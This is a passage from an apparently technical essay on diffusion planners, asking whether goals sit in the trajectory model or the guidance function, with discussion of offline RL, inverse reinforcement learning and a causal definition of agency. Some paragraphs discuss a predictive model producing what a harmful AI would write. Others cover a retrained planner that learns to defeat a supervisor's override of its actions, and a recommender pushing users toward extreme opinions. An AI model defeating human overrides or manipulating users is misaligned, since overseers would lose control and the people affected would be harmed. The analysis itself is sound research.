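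The failures fit this explanation. The cheetah's recordings never stop early, so a controller can stay within the data whether it runs well or badly. When the recordings came from both mediocre and expert controllers, the choice between them depended on the reward, and ATAC's score fell by half when the reward was wrong. Wrong rewards did almost no harm when all the recordings came from experts, because there was no bad behaviour to choose. The hopper recordings from many controllers also included more ways of staying up, and the true reward mattered a good deal there.

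The true reward still influenced the experiment through tuning. For each set of recordings and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings that affect the algorithm's pessimism and kept whichever did best on the true task. This probably raised the wrong-reward scores somewhat. But they did not tune Decision Transformer, and on the mediocre walker recordings it scored 76.6 with the true reward and between 75.5 and 75.8 with the three wrong ones. The effect also depends on the algorithm, since CQL's score on the same recordings dropped from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward.

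### How much carries over to diffusion planners

The proofs by Li and colleagues do not cover diffusion planners. ATAC with zero reward does more than imitate, because it looks ahead for policies that will still be inside the data much later. A diffusion planner without guidance only samples from what it has learned, so their results are no reason to expect it to outperform its demonstrators by 50 points.

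Here too, the data can fix an outcome whatever the reward. The factor p(τ) in p(τ)h(τ) acts much like pessimism, since it nearly rules out trajectories unlike the recordings. Suppose an engineer negates the returns of the delivery robot's three routes by mistake. The weights 1, 2 and 8 become 1, 1/2 and 1/8, and the robot takes route A 79% of the time, B 20% and C 2%. It now usually takes the route that the engineer meant to score lowest, but if all three routes end at the loading bay, it still delivers the parcel.

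The effect of stopping recordings early may also carry over to the trajectory model. If a training program draws 32-step windows at random, a recording of 1,000 steps provides 969 windows, while one that ended in a fall after 50 steps provides 19. The model would then be trained on many more examples of whatever keeps a body upright, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

A bias in the data can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that when this bias conflicts with the user's intent, even training with the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. They add that social biases in recordings may be hard to correct by changing the reward labels. If the robot's drivers had always avoided one wing of the building, a planner could keep avoiding it even with a guidance function that has no term for that wing.

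There is some direct evidence that diffusion planners retain tendencies from their data under guidance. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) examined planners that generate a batch of plans and pick the one a critic scores highest. In a large maze, small batches often lacked any high-value plan, because the model seldom generated one. Batches of 500 or 5,000 tended to include plans that were unlike anything in the data and that the critic scored far too highly, so the planner picked those. Engineers therefore can't reliably overcome the model's tendencies just by sampling more plans.

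Ki and colleagues instead leave the denoising network unchanged and train the distribution of the starting noise to produce better plans. They reward a plan's estimated value and penalise departures from the original noise distribution. They prove that if each starting noise leads to a different plan, this penalty is equivalent to penalising departures from the recorded behaviour. Their method did better than earlier diffusion planners on long tasks while staying close to the data by design. This is evidence that the recorded distribution of behaviour persists under guidance, which is a weaker finding than that a demonstrator's aim persists. In the maze, for example, some good plans are rare only because the controller seldom happened to make such trips.

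### A simulator and the agents it simulates

People who see the trajectory model as a pure predictor can accept all of this and still argue that a model of goal-directed behaviour need not have goals itself, just as a detective can predict where a burglar will go next without wanting to steal anything.

The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea for language models in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A model trained to predict text can continue a general's speech or a pacifist's, but it would be odd to say the model has both sets of aims. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The characters may have goals even if the simulator has none, much as animals seek food although the laws of physics that govern them have no goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) discusses how people might get useful work from such predictors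 by choosing the conditions under which they predict. One danger it describes is that the model might predict what a harmful AI would write. That text could do harm even though the model had no harmful aim.

In Diffuser, the trajectory model is like a simulator, and the recorded controllers are the agents it simulates. The comparison suits the maze well, because the recordings contain trips to many places and the model can continue any of them. It suits block stacking less well, because a single program made all the demonstrations and they all involve stacking, so the model has no controller with a different goal to simulate. Training penalised the network for wrong guesses about noise and never for a fallen tower, and the network would have learned to scatter the blocks if the demonstrator had scattered them. These facts explain where the network's tendency to stack came from, but the network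 still has that tendency.

The reply is much weaker once a robot carries out the predicted actions. During training, the network predicts what the demonstrator did, which is a fact independent of the prediction. When the robot is running, there is no demonstrator. The program sends the predicted action to the motors, so the robot performs it, and the next prediction starts from the result. If someone moves the T-shaped block, this cycle moves it back. Similarly, the detective's forecast is harmless until somebody builds a robot that carries out the burglar's predicted actions. That robot would take the silver even if the forecast itself had no such goal.

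The distinction between simulator and simulated agent supports the view that a network does not become an agent just by predicting one. Even so, goals can enter a planner without a guidance function. The unguided block stacker had none, and it built towers because its demonstrator had built them.

The distinction can still help predict what such a system will do. A simulation of a demonstrator should reproduce the demonstrator's limits, whereas a system that pursued the outcome in its own right might find better ways to reach it. Chi and colleagues measured how much the T-shaped block overlapped the target area at the end of each trial, where 1 is a perfect match. People averaged 0.84 and the robot 0.80. They also list as a limitation that the method can perform poorly when the demonstrations are inadequate. Both facts fit a robot that has adopted its demonstrators' aim and roughly their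 level of skill.

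## Why behaviour alone cannot show where the objective sits

Someone who watches a delivery robot go to the loading bay every day cannot tell whether its guidance function or its trajectory model favours the bay. Watching for longer doesn't help, because many pairs of model and guidance function produce the same behaviour.

### Moving a preference between the model and the guidance function

Take any function f that assigns a positive number to each trajectory. Multiplying the model by f and dividing the guidance function by f leaves their product unchanged:

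p(τ)h(τ) = [p(τ)f(τ)] × [h(τ)/f(τ)]

Dividing the first bracket by its sum over all trajectories gives a new trajectory model, and the second bracket is a new guidance function. The new pair generates every trajectory exactly as often as the old one. Since there are infinitely many choices of f, infinitely many pairs behave identically. If h = exp(J) and f = exp(g), replacing the old pair with the new one adds g to the logarithm of the model's probability and subtracts g from the return.

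The table shows three versions of the delivery robot, with the figures for routes A, B and C in that order.

| System | Model's probabilities | Guidance weights | How often the robot takes each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 2, 8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.064, 0.255, 0.681 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

System 1 is the robot from the earlier examples. Setting f to 0.5, 1 and 4 turns it into System 2. The model's probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the weights all become 2, which has the same effect as weights of 1. System 3's guidance function ranks the routes in the opposite order from System 1's, but its model generates route C so often that the robot still takes C 40% of the time.

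The identity holds only if f is positive wherever the model's probability is positive, since otherwise the second bracket would divide by zero. If there are infinitely many possible trajectories, the sum of p(τ)f(τ) must also be finite. No guidance function can restore a trajectory to which the model gives probability zero, so a model can replace System 1's only if it gives some probability to all three routes. The matching guidance function is then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, each divided by the model's probability for that route.

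The identity also assumes exact sampling. Diffuser samples approximately, and its errors may depend on how much of the preference is in the guidance function, so two real programs could behave slightly differently. To locate the objective from such differences, an observer would need to know in advance what errors to expect from each program.

Planners that select the best of a batch of unguided plans do not follow the formula. With 50 plans per batch, System 1 would take route C 99.5% of the time, while System 2, whose plans all score the same, would still take it 40% of the time. Even so, an observer could not tell from behaviour alone where the objective sits, because a model that generated C 99.5% of the time and B otherwise, with a critic that scored every plan equally, would behave just like System 1 with selection.

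### Changing the guidance function

Suppose an engineer gives Systems 1 and 2 the same new weights, 8, 2 and 1. In System 1 the products are 4.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so route C's probability falls to 0.1/5.5, or about 0.018. In System 2 the products are 2.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so it falls only to 0.4/3.4, or about 0.118. The two robots' behaviour was indistinguishable before the change, but System 2 now takes route C more than six times as often as System 1. System 3 already has these weights, so it still takes route C 40% of the time.

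By changing the weights, the engineer can therefore recover the model's probabilities, which she could not do by observation alone. She knows the new weights, so she can divide each route's new frequency by its weight. System 1's new frequencies are about 0.873, 0.109 and 0.018. Dividing them by 8, 2 and 1 gives numbers in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which are the model's original proportions. Making all the weights equal is simpler, since the robot then takes the routes with the model's probabilities.

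However, the engineer has to replace the old weights rather than multiply them by new ones. If she multiplies each system's existing weights by 8, 2 and 1, both systems take the routes with probabilities 0.706, 0.176 and 0.118. Adding a new penalty to an existing guidance function therefore does not show where the original preference sits. Changing the guide scale does help, because doubling it raises route C to 78% in System 1 and has no effect in System 2.

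Goal coordinates give a more extreme case. One robot's model learned from trips all over the building, and its program sets the loading bay as the end of each plan. Another robot's model learned only from trips to the bay, and its program sets no goal. The two can behave identically for years. If someone asks both to go to the car park, the first can plan a trip there, but the second can't, because its model gives every such trip probability zero.

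### Inferring what a person wants

The same problem arises when inferring what a person wants from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. A common method assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. Applied to the delivery robot, it would assign routes A and B equal returns and route C a return about 0.29 higher. The result would be the same for all three systems, including System 3, whose guidance function gives A a return about 2.1 higher than C's.

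This method assumes that people usually choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a decision procedure D, which they call a planner. D turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy, D(R), perfectly and tries to work out D and R from it.

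Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because D could ignore the reward and always output that policy. If nothing else narrows down R, even a cautious helper cannot rule out large mistakes. Whatever the helper does, it falls short of the best result under some possible reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and D outputs the policy anyway. In another, the person gets a reward for doing whatever they do, and D greedily maximises it. Any program that outputs a sensible pair can also be used to compute the policy, and turning the policy into one of these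 absurd pairs takes only a few more lines.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a pair from its mirror image, in which the reward function and the way D responds to reward are both reversed. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, and the program is barely longer. By this measure, a chess player who wants to win and plays well is about as simple as one who wants to lose but is so bad at losing that they play the same moves. System 3 is a milder case, in which the guidance function favours A but the model more than cancels its effect.

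Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program. Their claim that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much detail a sensible account would need. For example, it would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that observation alone is not enough to infer preferences, and that doing so also requires normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour.

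An engineer with a diffusion planner is in a better position because she knows that the model and the guidance function are multiplied together, and she can replace one of them. But the same difficulty arises within the trajectory model. Changing System 2's weights would show that its model generates route C 40% of the time, but not why. The drivers who made the recordings may have liked C, or they may have preferred A and often found it blocked.

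### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Even an observer who knows the decision procedure often cannot recover the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a change called potential-based shaping. Someone assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

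where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. The best policy stays the same whatever potentials are chosen.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potentials are 0 at the depot, 5 in the corridor, −3 in the lift and 9 at the loading bay. A robot that goes through the corridor collects an extra 5 and then an extra 4. A robot that takes the lift loses 3 and then gains 12. Both routes add 9 in total, so the changes give the robot no reason to prefer either one, even though they look like a bonus for the corridor and a penalty for the lift.

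*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Guided sampling has a different set of harmless changes. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the best policy, but it has the same effect as doubling the guide scale, so it changes how often the robot takes route C. Shaping is harmless if all the plans end in the same place, because it then adds the same constant to every return. But if a plan is too short to reach the bay, its return still includes the potential of its last state. A plan ending in the corridor would gain 5 and one ending in the lift would lose 3, so shaping would favour the corridor.

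*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are consistent with several kinds of behaviour. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less about its reward than one that makes mistakes in a known way, with worse mistakes being rarer, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward the agent stood to lose by making it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to agents that do not discount reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

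A preference can also be moved out of the reward function. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but that starts with the potential included in its estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and their behaviour is indistinguishable for a broad class of action-selection methods. This is close to moving f from the guidance function to the model.

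Someone who can observe an agent in more than one setting can do better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered agents that get a bonus of known size for keeping their choices varied. For a given policy π in a single environment, the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′) + v(s)

where λ is the size of the bonus, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and the sum runs over those states. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and it becomes the agent's expected future total from there. If a building has ten rooms and four possible moves in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy fixes only 30, because the four probabilities in each room must add up to one. The other ten are the free choices of v.

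If two such agents share a reward function but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments, observing both is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions and a negative result for problems that include something the agent's actions cannot affect, such as the weather.

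Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching an agent in more environments may not help. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, but only Cao and colleagues assume that the agent's decision procedure is known. An observer who doesn't know the procedure can attribute any surprising action in a new environment to a new kind of mistake.

Cao and colleagues want the true reward because it lets them predict how people will act when their circumstances change. A reward that merely fits past behaviour may be useless for that. Suppose a lift stops at floors 2 and 3 equally often. One reward function gives 4 for either floor, and another gives 10 for floor 2 and −2 for floor 3. Both give an average of 4 for taking the lift, so they lead to the same choices. In a building where the lift always stops at floor 3, the first still gives 4 but the second gives −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when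 rewards depend on the next state, two rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can differ by any amount in another, wherever an action's consequences have changed.

### Active inference and control as inference

Researchers also disagree about where to put preferences in a theory of action. Control as inference, which Diffuser uses, keeps them outside the model of the world, in an artificial variable that marks each step as optimal. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts them in the model. The model overestimates how often the agent will observe what it prefers, and the agent acts to make the prediction come true. On this account, a robot goes to the loading bay because its model predicts that it will see the loading bay.

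Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compared the two mathematically. They identify where value enters as the main difference, which resembles the difference between Systems 1 and 2. They also point out that in active inference, once preferences occupy the part of the model that predicts observations, that part no longer accurately forecasts what the agent would see. Similarly, System 2's model no longer records that the original drivers took route C only a tenth of the time.

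Unlike Systems 1 and 2, the two theories can lead to different behaviour. An active inference agent optimises a quantity that includes a term for how much it expects to learn, so a robot unsure whether a door is open has a reason to go and look. A control-as-inference agent has no such term and explores only by varying its actions at random. When the state cannot be observed directly, it also favours states that produce unambiguous observations, which an active inference agent does not.

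These differences depend on where the preference goes. Active inference normally puts it in the prior over observations, meaning how likely each observation is overall. Millidge and colleagues also tried putting it in the likelihood, meaning how likely each observation is in a given state. This produced exactly the objective that control as inference uses when the agent can observe the state directly. So moving a preference may change behaviour, although in guided sampling it does not, because f cancels.

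Other papers distinguish the two theories less sharply. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) agrees that active inference encodes goals through priors and control as inference through conditioning. But *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control, and *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats active inference as a form of control as inference. Instead of an explicit reward function, the model in the 2026 paper has a distribution over preferred future observations, which multiplies the rest of the model much as h multiplies p. An engineer could replace that distribution and keep the rest, so a preference can be part of a model and still be separable from the rest of it.

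Diffuser does not fit either theory exactly. Control as inference often starts by treating all actions as equally likely, so any preference among them must come from the reward. Diffuser's model instead makes the recorded controllers' usual actions more likely. One can describe that tendency as a prior, or as a reward, since its strength can be expressed as a return.

### What the code and the training history settle

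An engineer might reply that the people who build a real planner can inspect its parts. The guidance function and the trajectory model are in separate files. Engineers trained the two separately, as Janner and colleagues did, and they know what data they used. They can tell whether they have System 1 or System 2 by sampling from the model and evaluating the guidance function on a few routes.

The identity limits only what people can learn by watching the robot. Someone with the code knows how the planner was built and which parts can be edited, and can use the two factors to predict what changing the weights would do.

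But the code does not show which factor carries the preferences that produce the robot's behaviour. Suppose engineers record thousands of System 1's deliveries and train a new model on them by ordinary noise prediction. The new model gives the routes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so without a guidance function it behaves like System 2. It generates route C four times as often as the original model does without guidance, because System 1's guidance function shaped the deliveries used for training. Someone judging by the new model's code and training objective would miss this preference, since its guidance file is empty and its training used no reward.

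A similar transfer can happen without a second planner. If training multiplies each recording's error by h(τ), the ideal result is a model proportional to p(τ)h(τ), which already contains the whole preference. Leaving the guidance function on then applies the preference twice, so the robot takes route C 78% of the time instead of 40%.

A complete history would reveal both transfers, since it would include where the recordings came from and how the program weighted them. If the demonstrators were human, however, their aims would not be in any file. To separate those aims from habits and mistakes, the engineer would need assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

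With access to both the model and the guidance function, one can calculate what each contributes. In System 1, the model makes route A six times as likely as C, and the guidance function favours C by a factor of eight, so C ends up 8/6, or about 1.33, times as likely as A. In System 2, the model alone makes C about 1.33 times as likely as A. This calculation doesn't show whether a contribution is a preference. System 1's model may favour A because the drivers liked it, or because a door on route C was usually locked, in which case the factor of six reflects a constraint of the building rather than a preference.

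Janner and colleagues allow the guidance function h to carry evidence, such as earlier observations, as well as goals and rewards. A weight of zero on route A could mean that the corridor is impassable or that someone wants the robot to stay out of it, and the robot would plan the same way in both cases. In the maze tasks, the program writes a fact (the current position) and a goal into the plan by the same operation. When one of these entries doesn't match the robot's location, the program has to change the entry if it is the current position, but the robot has to move if it is the goal.

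## A causal test of agency applied to the parts and the whole

Giving two delivery robots the same new guidance weights revealed a difference between them that observation could not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define agency. It proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects on the world.

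A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would probably charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet it, even though it stops the water, because the rock wouldn't be bigger if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

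If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It would also go left if they kept the cheese on the right 90% of the time but made the ice so slippery that the mouse slipped 75% of the time. If they made both changes, right would again be the better choice.

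The causal diagram for this example has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U. Each also has a mechanism node, which represents how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for D, the slip probability for X, and the probability that the cheese is on the right for U.

A mechanism intervention changes how one variable depends on others and gives the system under test the chance to adapt. For example, the experimenters could make the ice worse in every trial and record the mouse's choices once it had got used to the change. Pushing the mouse into the wrong square in a single trial would not count, because the mouse would have no chance to change its rule beforehand.

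To find out which mechanisms affect each other, the experimenters hold all but two of them fixed, vary one of the two and see whether the other changes. The mouse's decision rule turns out to respond to both the ice and the location of the cheese. But the ice matters to the mouse only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with what they call terminal edges. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

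- V's mechanism still responds to W's when nothing further along depends on W.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's when nothing further along depends on V.

The arrow from the cheese's location to the decision rule meets both conditions. Nothing in the diagram depends on U, so there are no effects to remove, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition, because if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would ignore the ice.

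A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. The method therefore identifies D as the decision and U as the utility without the assumption that the mouse wants cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right diagram under several assumptions. The agents must choose the best available policy after every change, and the experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its predecessors in any way they like. The proof also assumes that no two agents share a utility. If a person and a robot assistant do, the method wrongly treats them as one agent.

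### Thermostats and frozen networks

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. A trained policy usually stays the same after training, whatever effects its actions have, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

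A diffusion planner's networks are also frozen while it runs. Its replanning loop responds to the robot's current position, but always by the same rule, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature. This can make the planner look more adaptive than it is. The robot that pushed the T-shaped block back onto its target had recovered from a change to the block's position, not from a change to what its own movements did. One way to test it by this definition would be to swap left and right in its controls for many trials and see whether it learned to compensate.

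Frozen weights do not always prevent adaptation. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the definition into three conditions that a system can meet to varying degrees. The system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They count a language model's use of the conversation so far as adaptation, although its parameters stay the same. Similarly, a planner trained in mazes with normal and reversed steering could work out which kind of maze it is in if it received its last few commands and movements as input. It would then pass the test with frozen weights. Diffuser can't do this in its maze tasks because it receives only the current state and the goal.

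### Four changes to a maze planner

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss diffusion planners. Applying their definition to one is a thought experiment, and the results below are deduced from how these planners work, not measured.

Imagine a ball in a corridor with an exit at each end. The command "east" pushes it east and "west" pushes it west. The trajectory model has learned from recorded trips to both exits, and it generates positions as well as commands. The guidance function favours plans that end at the east exit, where there is also a real reward. The planner replans after every step. An experimenter can change this set-up in four ways:

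- make the guidance function favour the west exit;
- reverse the steering, so that "east" pushes the ball west, and keep everything else frozen;
- reverse the steering, collect new recordings and retrain;
- move the real reward to the west exit, and either freeze the guidance function or learn it again.

The results depend on the kind of guidance function. A hand-written one might be a formula that rewards planned positions close to the exit. A learned one is a network trained to predict the reward in the recordings. A third kind contains its own dynamics model, which predicts where a series of commands will lead, and scores that prediction against a desired outcome. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) uses this kind to steer robot arms. The last column of the table covers the whole development process, including engineers who know about each change and want the ball to reach the real reward.

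| Change | Hand-written guidance | Learned guidance | Guidance with its own dynamics model | Whole development process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the guidance function favour the west exit | Ball goes west | Ball goes west | Ball goes west | Engineers restore the old function |
| Reverse the steering, freeze everything | Planner still commands "east", so the ball goes west | Same | Same | Freezing stops the process |
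| Reverse the steering, collect new data, retrain | Planner commands "west" and the ball goes east; only the trajectory model has changed | Same behaviour; both networks have changed | Same behaviour; the dynamics model has changed, and so has the trajectory model | Ball goes east |
| Move the real reward west, freeze the guidance function | Ball goes east | Ball goes east | Ball goes east | Freezing stops this part of the process |
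| Move the real reward west, learn the guidance function again | Nothing to learn; the ball goes east until someone rewrites the formula | Ball goes west | Ball goes east until someone supplies a new desired outcome | Ball goes west |

Changing the guidance function redirects the ball in every kind of planner. This confirms that the planners are easy to retarget, but it doesn't test whether they are agents, because the commands have the same effects as before. Kenton and colleagues raise a related problem for Alex Flint's 2020 proposal that one mark of an optimising system is that it can be redirected towards a different target. They point out that changing almost any variable changes the outcome, so a changed outcome can't easily show which variable is the decision. A wall across the corridor would also change where the ball ends up, without being the agent.

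Reversing the steering tests for agency, and every frozen planner fails the test. Each time the planner detects that the ball has moved west, it makes a new plan to go east and sends the same command, which moves the ball further from the target exit.

Retraining solves the problem, as long as the new recordings include trips to the east exit. If the guidance function is hand-written, it stays the same and only the trajectory model changes, learning that "west" now pushes the ball east. This seriously challenges the view that agency enters only with the guidance function, because the adaptation that defines an agent happens in the trajectory model. But this doesn't show that the trajectory model is the agent. Without guidance, the retrained model would go to both exits, as the recorded trips did, and it would not have adapted in order to reach either of them.

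A model trained on an expert's recordings may owe its adaptation to the expert. If the unguided block stacker's controls changed and engineers retrained it on new demonstrations, it would probably keep building towers. But the program that made the demonstrations would have had to plan for the new controls first, and the network would be copying that program's solution.

The third kind of guidance function is the best case for the guidance-only view. If engineers retrain only the dynamics model inside it, its score will favour "west" commands. The ball can then go east again, provided the old trajectory model generates those commands often enough. The guidance function supplies the adaptation here, but only because it contains a predictive model as well as an objective. The case therefore does not support a clean division between a part that predicts and a part that has the agency.

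A learned guidance function also responds to the world, though less obviously. Moving the real reward in the maze changes the recorded rewards, which change the learned guidance function, which changes the plans. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in recommender systems, which might push people towards extreme opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that a recommender could avoid this by maximising the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the user model learned from past clicks, any change in how recommendations affect people would change its predictions, and therefore the recommendations. The system would then still be adapting to its own influence on people.

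Reversed steering is a simple case of someone overriding a system's actions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a decision problem in which a person can override an agent's actions, and note that the agent would generally do worse if it ignored what it knew about the overrides. Suppose a supervisor tries to keep the ball away from the east exit by swapping the two commands, so that "east" pushes the ball west and "west" pushes it east. A frozen planner would never adapt to the swap. If engineers retrained the planner on recordings of the overridden trips, it could learn to command "west" and reach the east exit, although nobody intended it to defeat the supervisor.

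### Actor and critic

Kenton and colleagues' example closest to a guided planner is a reinforcement learning system with an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action A, which leads to a state S, which determines a reward R. The critic outputs Q, a list of the rewards it predicts for each possible action. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right. Neither has the reward itself as its utility.

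Suppose that reaching a charger gives a reward of 1, and that the actor reaches it 20% of the time by going left and 70% of the time by going right. The critic predicts 0.2 for left and 0.7 for right, so the actor goes right. The experimenters then change the state mechanism by swapping the two probabilities. If they hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps going right and reaches the charger only 20% of the time. If they let the critic learn, its predictions become 0.7 for left and 0.2 for right, and the actor goes left. So the critic responds to the state mechanism, and the actor responds to it only through the critic. The method correctly identifies two agents, the actor with utility Y and the critic with utility W.

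In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used this kind of system to question whether causal diagrams reliably show what a system is trying to influence. In practice, this system is trying to influence the state, since it chooses whichever action is most likely to reach the charger. A causal diagram can imply otherwise. The actor simply acts on the critic's output, so it seems reasonable to draw the actor as an ordinary variable and treat the critic as the only agent. The standard rule for a diagram with one agent is that the agent has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. The critic's output affects W through Y, and neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the rule implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state.

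Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram is wrong. The actor is an agent too, so a rule for single agents does not apply, and a rule for several agents would have to capture what the actor and critic bring about jointly. They also offer a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. The action is now the decision, the reward is the utility, and the state lies on the path between them, so the system has an incentive to influence the state, as expected.

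However, they gave no argument that the coarser diagram is accurate, as Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out. These three supply a proof for a system with two actions and two states. Let s_a be the probability that action a leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of reward in states 0 and 1. The critic's best prediction for action a is

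Q(a) = r₀(1 − s_a) + r₁s_a

This equals the expected reward from that action. An actor that picks the action with the highest Q therefore makes the same choice as a single agent maximising reward, whatever the values of s and r. Any change to the state or reward mechanism has the same effect in both diagrams.

The result depends on whether the critic can change in response to the swap. The coarser diagram has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent an experiment that holds the critic fixed. In the charger example, the diagram predicts that the system will go left after the swap, which is wrong if the critic's predictions are frozen.

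### The sampler as actor and the guidance function as critic

In a diffusion planner, the sampler resembles the actor and the guidance function resembles the critic. The sampler responds to the guidance function's scores and does not receive the real reward. The resemblance is closest in planners like Diffuser on the walking tasks, where the guidance function J is a network that predicts reward, much like Q. It also suggests how a planner could pursue a reward that none of its parts pursues alone.

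The comparison fails in several ways. Most importantly, the critic in the proof always responds to changes in the world, while J is frozen when the planner runs. The coarser diagram therefore suits a planner only while its engineers keep retraining J. If the guidance function is hand-written, the person who writes the formula takes on the critic's role of tracking the reward.

The sampler also has a source of information that the actor lacks, since the actor learns about changes to the state mechanism only through the critic. When the steering reverses, a planner with a hand-written guidance function adapts through its retrained trajectory model, not through the guidance function. A diagram of this planner in the style of the actor-critic diagram would need a third part, with its own arrow from the state mechanism.

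The actor picks the action that the critic ranks first, but the sampler doesn't simply choose the highest score. The delivery robot takes route C, which has the highest weight, only 40% of the time, so the sampler doesn't give the best response that Kenton and colleagues assume. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other standards of rationality in their definition, and one could define a standard that fits guided sampling. However, their proof about the actor and critic would not automatically apply to it.

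Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that parts whose mechanisms respond to nothing cannot form a non-trivial agent when treated as a single unit. Any variable is trivially an agent, because whatever it does is optimal for a constant utility. A non-trivial agent must have a policy that differs between at least two sets of circumstances. The proof requires that every possible change in the coarser description, which treats the parts as one unit, correspond to a possible change among the parts. It also requires that the coarser description keep all of the unit's possible inputs distinct.

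The frozen maze planner appears to be a case of this. Its trajectory model, guidance function, sampler and replanning loop all work the same way whatever happens to the steering or the reward, and combining them doesn't produce a system that responds to such changes. Treating the coupled system as the agent therefore has the same problem as treating the guidance function as the agent, unless the system also includes something that adapts, such as the training process.

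### Whether the choice of variables makes the dispute verbal

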